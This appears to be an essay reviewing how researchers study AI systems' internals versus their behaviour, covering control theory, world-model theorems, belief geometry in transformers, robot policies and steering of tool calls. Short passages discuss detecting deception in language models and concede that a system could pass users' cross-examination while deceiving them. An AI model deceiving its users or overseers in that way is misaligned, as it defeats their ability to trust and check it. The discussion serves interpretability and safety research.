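Friedman and Duede propose "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis" as an alternative. Investigators would vary a model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and the earlier text in its context, and observe how its behaviour changes. They would prefer severe tests, which a system without the ability in question would almost certainly fail. In one study that Friedman and Duede recommend, researchers asked models for opinions on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and recorded whether the models then chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

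Friedman and Duede also draw on a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, which describes research on weakly electric fish. These fish sense objects through distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish at once. By watching fish hunt, they learned that whole-body signals mostly came from other fish, while prey affected only a small area. When they applied small, local signals instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

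The fish are a good argument for observing behaviour before experimenting on internals. But the researchers gained a better account of the internals, so the case supports combining the two kinds of study. The argument about belief and acceptance does too, because it shows that recording a network in one context isn't enough. An investigator could record the same direction while raising the stakes and keeping the evidence constant, and then while changing the evidence and keeping the stakes constant.

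Intervening on a model's internals can separate abilities that usually appear together. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a 2026 experiment on how Claude uses the fact that a text is in Spanish. After the intervention, Claude answered "Victor Hugo" to a question that depended on this fact, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Claude therefore seems to have one route for producing the language and another for reasoning about it. Someone who observed only Claude's normal behaviour would have had no reason to distinguish the two.

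Behaviour is also hard to interpret. If a friend says that a book is at home when it is in her bag, she may be lying or she may have forgotten, depending on what she believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, but are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of a language model, so many combinations of the two could explain the same statement. The paper suggests that models which act, such as coding agents, may be easier to study because their actions can contradict what they say.

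### Predicting what a system will do

The argument from coupling is sound for predictions that rely on internals alone. The cart's controller is consistent with a final distance of either 0.05 metres or 20 metres. But people who study only behaviour face the same problem. If they tested the cart only with normal wiring, they would have no evidence about what it does with swapped wires, and they wouldn't have the rule they need to calculate it.

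Friedman and Duede admit that behaviour in one context need not continue in another. They consider the resulting slow progress appropriate for a powerful technology. This is a reasonable guide to research, but it leaves their method weakest in untested situations, where developers most want predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on such predictions. Even if an agent is guided by a model of the world, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment.

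An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can sometimes reveal facts about its environment. Planning uses the environment and the goal to find a policy, and other methods use the environment and the policy to infer the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover the environment from a policy and its goals. In the case of the cart, someone who knew that the rule u = −x brought the cart to the lamp could infer that b was positive. They couldn't infer its size, because the rule works for every positive b.

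An agent that can pursue many goals reveals more. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability, and the agent must choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k in its next 10 pulls. If the probability is 0.7, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. This switch shows that it acts on a probability of about 0.7.

Richens and colleagues prove that the same idea works in general. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, P̂ is the estimate recovered from the policy, n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent, then

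|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most 0.10 if the agent can handle 50-step goals, and at most 0.03 if it can handle 500-step goals. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers got fairly accurate estimates even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

These results limit how far one can generalise from Brooks's robots, which worked without a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, but an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks must have learned one, at least implicitly. The original proof assumed the agent observes everything in its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that observe only part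 of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random.

The theorem is about policies, so it doesn't show that any particular direction in a network encodes the lever's probability, or that the agent uses its model to plan. The recovered model also describes the environment in which the agent succeeds. If someone changes the lever after training, the agent's policy may still reflect the old probability. So an investigator who wants to predict how a capable agent will act in deployment may learn something about its original environment from the agent, but still has to find out what has changed.

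Examining a system's internals can support a guarantee, which testing its behaviour cannot do. Suppose an engineer limits the cart's signal to values between −1 and 1. With b equal to −1, the cart still flees the lamp, but after 3 seconds it is only 4 metres away instead of 20. Anyone who reads the new rule knows that the signal will not exceed 1 in any environment. No number of tests with normal wiring could establish that. Nobody has a list of features for a large language model that is reliable enough to support a comparable guarantee. The reasons, given in the section on whether networks divide into meaningful parts, have nothing to do with coupling.

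Some critics argue that the quickest way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its exact environment. Small errors do grow very fast in some systems. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point. An error of one part in a billion in the starting value grows to about the size of the whole range after 30 steps. Knowing the rule doesn't prevent this, but a test run with the same starting error would also fail to predict the number. The rule still shows that the number will stay between 0 and 1, and for safety, knowing such a limit is often more useful than knowing the exact path.

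Internals can also help explain a failure that has already occurred. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through grids towards a goal square. When they left a key in the grid but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a wrong move comes from the wrong goal or from a mistake about the layout. In their main experiments, the researchers used probes to decode a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that is wrong for the real grid can therefore be right for the model's map of it. Predicting the next failure requires knowing which kind of mistake the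 model tends to make.

### Explaining a system to the people who use it

Pafla and colleagues think that an explanation is something people achieve by using a system, not something they extract from inside it. One of their demonstrations takes place in a clinic that has to decide whether to send patients with chest pain to a heart specialist the same day. The clinic uses a score:

s = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause unrelated to the heart).

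An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if not, and a score of at least 2 sends the patient to the specialist. A patient over 65 has an abnormal ECG, and the troponin result hasn't arrived, so the score is 1.5. When the result comes back high, a nurse changes that entry to 1, and the score becomes 2.5. A doctor asks why the patient is going to the specialist, and the nurse answers that the ECG was abnormal and troponin was raised.

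Later the clinic tries a chatbot, which recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what it would recommend if only the troponin result changed. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but it would still lean towards the specialist. This gives the staff no fixed relation between the facts and the recommendation to check or dispute.

This is a good criticism of fluent explanations. However, the score is useful because its internal parts are visible and match the clinic's categories, so the demonstration supports systems with readable parts, including the labelled models that Albarracin and colleagues want to build. Pafla and colleagues accept that chatbots could become explainable if they exposed intermediate steps that people could edit, and that existing tools help experts find faults. They doubt that these tools are suited to everyday use. They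 say that attribution graphs are readable for about 35 per cent of prompts, which is more than Anthropic's own estimate but still too few for a nurse with a waiting patient to rely on.

In another demonstration, patients take numbered tickets and wait for their numbers to appear on a screen. The screen shows 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44. People argue and crowd around the desk. An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied" and lists its reasons, such as stronger symptoms, but the arguments continue. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident and that the next two calls will be emergencies, after which the screen will return to ticket 10. She points out a banner that will appear when an emergency takes priority. The patients sit down again.

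Pafla and colleagues conclude that the list of internal reasons failed because people couldn't learn from it what to expect or do next. They consider the objection that the assistant merely lacked information, and could have said what the clerk said if it had had a camera and news of the accident. They reply that more information helps only if it lets the system take part in running the queue.

The clerk example does show that a correct list of causes can be a poor explanation for the people affected. But her announcement would have calmed the patients just as well for a few minutes if it had been false, with no accident and a faulty screen calling random numbers. To know whether it was true, someone had to find out why the screen was skipping numbers, which is a question about the mechanism. Pafla and colleagues cite experiments that show the same problem, in which people gave up correct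 answers after seeing convincing but misleading explanations from an AI system.

Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI*, by the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers, defends a similar approach with this danger in mind. When people decide whether to trust one another, they ask for reasons, pose hypothetical cases and notice contradictions. Chater and Myers think users should do the same with AI systems but not take the answers at face value, since people often invent plausible reasons for their own actions without realising it. They concede that a system could pass all these checks while actively deceiving its users, and that understanding internal mechanisms therefore still matters for safety. The clinic's staff could not distinguish a deceptive system that handled cross-examination well from an honest one, so they would depend on someone else having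 examined its internal mechanisms.

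## How to study the internals of a system that acts

A system's internals are harder to study when its outputs change its later inputs. Suppose a delivery robot has a direction in its activations that is active whenever it goes through a door. The direction may cause the behaviour, by making the robot move forward when it sees an open door. It may instead result from the behaviour, because going through a door fills the camera's view with the door frame. Or the direction may reflect a regularity that the robot created. If the robot always travels along the left-hand wall, a direction that represents "wall on the left" will be active at every door.

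A network that labels a fixed set of photographs doesn't raise the last two possibilities, because nothing it does affects which photograph comes next.

### A procedure for closed loops

Researchers can separate these cases by combining five steps.

1. Decide where the system ends. A robot's camera and motors can count as part of the system or as part of its environment, and so can a language model's files. This choice determines what counts as an input, but no measurement shows that it is the right choice.
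2. Record the internal states, the actions and the state of the environment together. The record shows what goes with what, and what comes first. It doesn't show what causes what.
3. Cut the loop and replay the recorded inputs. As with Beer's agent, a complete record reproduces the original internal states. A researcher can then change one of them and see its direct effect on the outputs, but not how those outputs would have changed what came next.
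4. Change the same internal state while the loop runs. This shows the total effect on behaviour, including whatever the environment adds or cancels. Only a comparison with the replay shows how much the environment contributed.
5. Repeat the tests in a changed environment. Sending the robot along the right-hand wall would separate a direction for doors from one for left-hand walls. It wouldn't rule out other regularities that the new environment shares with the old one.

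The cart from the previous section shows how far a replay and a live test can differ. Suppose a researcher adds 0.1 to its controller's signal, u = −x, for 3 seconds. In a replay, the signal is 0.1 too high throughout, which would shift the cart by 0.3 metres if nothing corrected it. When the loop runs, the shift d follows

d′ = b(0.1 − d).

With normal wiring (b = 1), d reaches only 0.095 metres, because the controller corrects most of the error. With swapped wires (b = −1), the cart ends up 1.9 metres from where it would have been. So a feature that has little effect in a live test may matter a lot to the controller, if the rest of the loop compensates for the change.

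Beer ran a test of this kind when he cut a connection mid-task. The ecologically sensitive analysis that Friedman and Duede recommend varies the environment but doesn't change the internals.

### A maze and a network as one system

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, carried out most of these steps on one agent. The agent moves through mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with about 30 per cent of the squares blocked, and sees only the 3 by 3 patch around it. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to the start but keeps its memory, so it can improve its route. In each round of simulated evolution, Jin and Jia tested 100,000 altered copies of the agent's network on 200 new mazes and favoured those with the shortest final routes. The resulting agent reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 unseen mazes.

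Jin and Jia describe the agent and the maze with three equations:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(q(t))), a(t) = g(h(t)), q(t+1) = e(q(t), a(t)).

Here h is the network's internal state, q is the agent's position, o is what it sees there and a is its action. They call the pair (q, h) a hybrid dynamical system, because positions change in jumps while activations vary continuously. An agent that has settled on a route repeats it after every return to the start, so the pair traces a closed path, called a *limit cycle*.

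Small disturbances to a stable cycle die out, so their rate of growth, the Lyapunov exponent, is negative. Jin and Jia's measurements peak at about −0.004 for the trained network and +0.028 for a random one, but elsewhere they give −0.1 to −0.4 as typical of mature cycles. If these are rates per step, a disturbance takes about 170 steps to halve at −0.004 and 7 steps at −0.1. Either rate makes the cycle stable, but at the slower one it would hardly recover within one trip through the maze.

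The researchers also cut the loop between the agent's actions and its observations. They started the network from random internal states, fed it a fixed sequence of observations from a good route, and found that it could return to the same cycle. This suggests that the network had stored the route. But they kept only the runs in which the agent's actions matched that route, and the observations came from the route too, so the test provides little evidence of how strongly the cycle attracts other states.

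To find out what the internal states encode, Jin and Jia turned each path into a small image and looked for directions in the network's activity that varied with the images. The ten best-matched pairs of directions all had correlations above 0.8. They then gave agents the matched part of the internal state from the best route. The agents settled on a route in about 50 steps, rather than the usual 250 or so, even with the rest of the state randomised. When the researchers randomised the matched part and kept the rest, agents again took about 250 steps.

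The study supports a mixture of the two pictures. Jin and Jia used the maze to define the cycles, but they found a part of the network's state that controls navigation. That part needn't consist of separate features for direction and distance, since a state copied from the best route may simply contain a memory of it. They conclude that continued interaction is enough for a network to form a spatial model. Their comparisons with random networks and with agents that lacked memory or repeated attempts don't show whether a network could learn the same thing from recordings.

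### Does every successful regulator have a model?

A much older argument suggests that researchers should always expect to find a model inside a successful agent. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator and a system that jointly produce an outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it minimized the entropy of the outcomes, which roughly means that the outcomes varied as little as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system.

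Suppose a heater must keep a room at a constant temperature in changing weather. If it sometimes used two settings in the same weather, and these led to different room temperatures, using only the setting that led to the more common temperature would make the temperature more uniform. If both settings led to the same temperature, one of them would be unnecessary. So the simplest optimal heater uses one setting for each kind of weather.

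Conant and Ashby call such a heater a model of the weather because its settings are a function of the weather, which is a weak sense of "model". John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that an optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose a response, but it need not do this internally. Conant and Ashby also allowed that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those regulators unnecessarily complex.

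In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a different result, which covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. They assume that time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. An observer says which combinations of agent state x and environment state y are acceptable. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set R of acceptable combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

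For example, a pump has to keep the water in a tank at level 1, 2 or 3. The level rises by one each step while the pump is on and falls by one while it is off. The pump switches on at level 1, switches off at level 3 and otherwise stays as it is. If the pump starts on at level 1, the pump and tank cycle endlessly through four combinations: on at 1, on at 2, off at 3 and off at 2. These form the set R.

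An observer can now assign beliefs to the pump:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

When the pump is on, it "believes" that the level is 1 or 2, and when it is off, that the level is 2 or 3. These beliefs update correctly. If the pump is on and the level is 1 or 2, the next level must be 2 or 3. If the sensor then shows 3, the pump switches off, and its new belief includes 3. If the sensor shows 2, the pump stays on and still believes that the level is 1 or 2, which is true but vaguer than it could be. The theorem allows this kind of forgetting. The general proof works the same way, because a pair that never leaves R always has an environment state that fits the belief assigned to the agent.

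| | Conant and Ashby | Virgo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Outcomes vary as little as possible | The pair stays within acceptable states |
| Which regulators have models | The simplest optimal ones | All successful ones |
| What a model is | A fixed response to each state of the system | Beliefs that change consistently with what the agent senses |
| What the model depends on | The regulator's responses | The system and the observer's choices |

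The model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. An observer can credit it with a belief about the door, but that belief never changes because the doorstop has only one state. The model also depends on where the observer draws the boundary, what they take the goal to be and which set R they pick.

This result favours the coupling picture, since the beliefs come from how the agent and its environment change together. It doesn't show where in a network a researcher should look, or whether there is anything to find beyond what the pump has. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee because it assumes the agent is competent at many goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also strengthens that theorem by showing that, with goals of up to n steps, the error in the recovered model can shrink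 in proportion to (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

### Beliefs in the activations of predictors

Experiments can test whether a network encodes beliefs in a form that researchers can read. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial data for which they could calculate the beliefs of a perfect observer.

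One example is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment thinks the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random one. If the observer then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1, which had probability 1/3, or a random 1, which had probability 1/6. The next digit is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, the one after it must be 0. In general, if η lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability that each state produces x and leads to each possible next state, then the observer's new belief after seeing x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

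Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction about the next digit. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the next digit is random, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, as they were at the start. But now the observer also knows that the digit after that will be 0. One might expect a network trained only to predict the next digit to lose this distinction.

The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on such processes and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in their activations. For one process, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space that reproduced it. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed. For another process, in which many different beliefs lead to the same next prediction, distances between activations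 matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). In that case they had to combine the activations of all the layers to find the beliefs.

These results support a broad version of the feature-based account. The content is inside the network, and a linear method can read it. But each belief is a position in a space of several dimensions, so a list of separate on-or-off features would describe it badly.

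*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) also found that networks divide such spaces into parts. The study combined five hidden processes into a single stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the activations settled into about 10. When the processes were not fully separable, the networks still began by tracking them separately, even though this made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually. This is good evidence that training favours internal parts, although the researchers had built the parts into the data.

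Others have extended the work to different networks and data. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in more than one kind of network, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies linear probes to transformers trained on games with chance and hidden information. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, study data that mix several sources and find that each source has a region of activation space that grows or shrinks with the evidence for that source.

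The networks in both of Shai's studies were passive predictors, whose outputs had no effect on the process they tracked. An agent's beliefs have to account for its own actions, so T would depend on what the agent did as well as what it saw. An agent can also do without beliefs about situations that its habits keep it out of.

### Robots

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5. They then ran simulated robots with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. In a middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9 per cent of the variation, but the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA builds each movement from parts with 256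 possible values, so a small error can select the wrong value. The robot then tends to stop, and because its view no longer changes, it stays stopped. π0.5 produces continuous movements and still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time, whichever tested layer the researchers replaced. The reconstruction scores did not predict this difference between the models.

Jin and colleagues looked for features that matter by identifying recurring events in the robot's movements, such as grasping an object, and ranking features by how sharply their activity changed at those events. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off one of the top features lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points on average. Switching off a feature chosen for high average activity lowered it by about 4 points, and switching off a random one didn't lower it. But in another test, amplifying a feature from the random group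 by half made π0.5 lift a bowl about 6 centimetres higher, and the model still completed the task in all 30 trials.

Single features can change what a robot does as it senses and acts, which supports the view that features cause behavior. The evidence about what those features mean is much weaker. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, switching off almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so the failures don't show what any particular feature represented.

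In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether such models act on an idea of the task or replay movements towards fixed places. They recorded activations during one task and wrote them into the model at every step while it faced a different scene. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, but two other models did so only slightly more than half the time. In a test with a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs the arm went to the old position and closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

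Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations are tied to fixed positions and carry no understanding of the scene. The conclusion may be right, but the injections are weak evidence for it. In the main experiment, they overwrote two late layers of the part of the model that generates movements. Those layers would have to specify where the arm goes even in a robot that understood its task perfectly, and overwriting them at every step prevented the robot from correcting its movement to fit the new scene. A simple change to the environment provides better evidence. A model that normally puts a can of soup in a basket puts the can on the floor when someone moves the basket five centimetres to the left.

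Their work on instructions also shows that probes alone can mislead. Probes could easily read the instruction from the models' activations, but it had little effect on what most of the models did when the scene made the goal obvious. With no instruction, a later version of OpenVLA succeeded 96 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 12 per cent on another. The study supports a mixture of the feature-based and embodied views, because internal states control the movements, but what the movements achieve depends on objects being where they were in training.

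### Agents that use tools

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that a single verb in a request can determine whether a language model calls a tool or answers in text. The model Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function but answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over 300 such pairs of requests to get one direction. Adding this direction to the activations for new "discuss"-type requests always produced a tool call, and subtracting it from those for "write"-type requests always prevented one.

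They then tried the same direction in long customer-service conversations, where the model had at least 16 tools and thousands of tokens of history. Subtracting it prevented 36.7 per cent of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70 per cent of the cases where the model would have replied in text. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a similar direction that changes whether a model calls a tool but has little effect on which tool it calls.

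This is strong evidence that a feature influences the decision, and the weaker effect in real conversations shows why researchers should test features there. But Gong and colleagues measured one decision at a time. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also measured what happened next. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method scored 42 per cent on the initial decision about using a tool, slightly better than a written instruction, which scored 40.5 per cent. On the follow-up, the steering method scored 16.25 per cent and the instruction scored 24.5 per cent. A direction can therefore control a decision without reliably controlling the interaction that follows, which supports a mixture of the two pictures.

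Tool calls also depend on one another, as when an agent looks up a customer's number and then uses it to find an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained a probe to tell which earlier calls had supplied information to later ones. Given one dependent pair of calls and one independent pair, the probe scored the dependent pair higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a method that used only the order of the calls.

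Sun and Kazakov then replaced activations at an earlier call with those from another conversation. The probe's later readings shifted towards the other conversation's pattern, but the model's tool call stayed the same. The model thus carries forward a record of how its calls depend on one another. The probe's ability to read this record fits the feature picture, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses the record to decide what to do next. The record may be only a consequence of earlier calls, or it may affect choices that this test did not measure.
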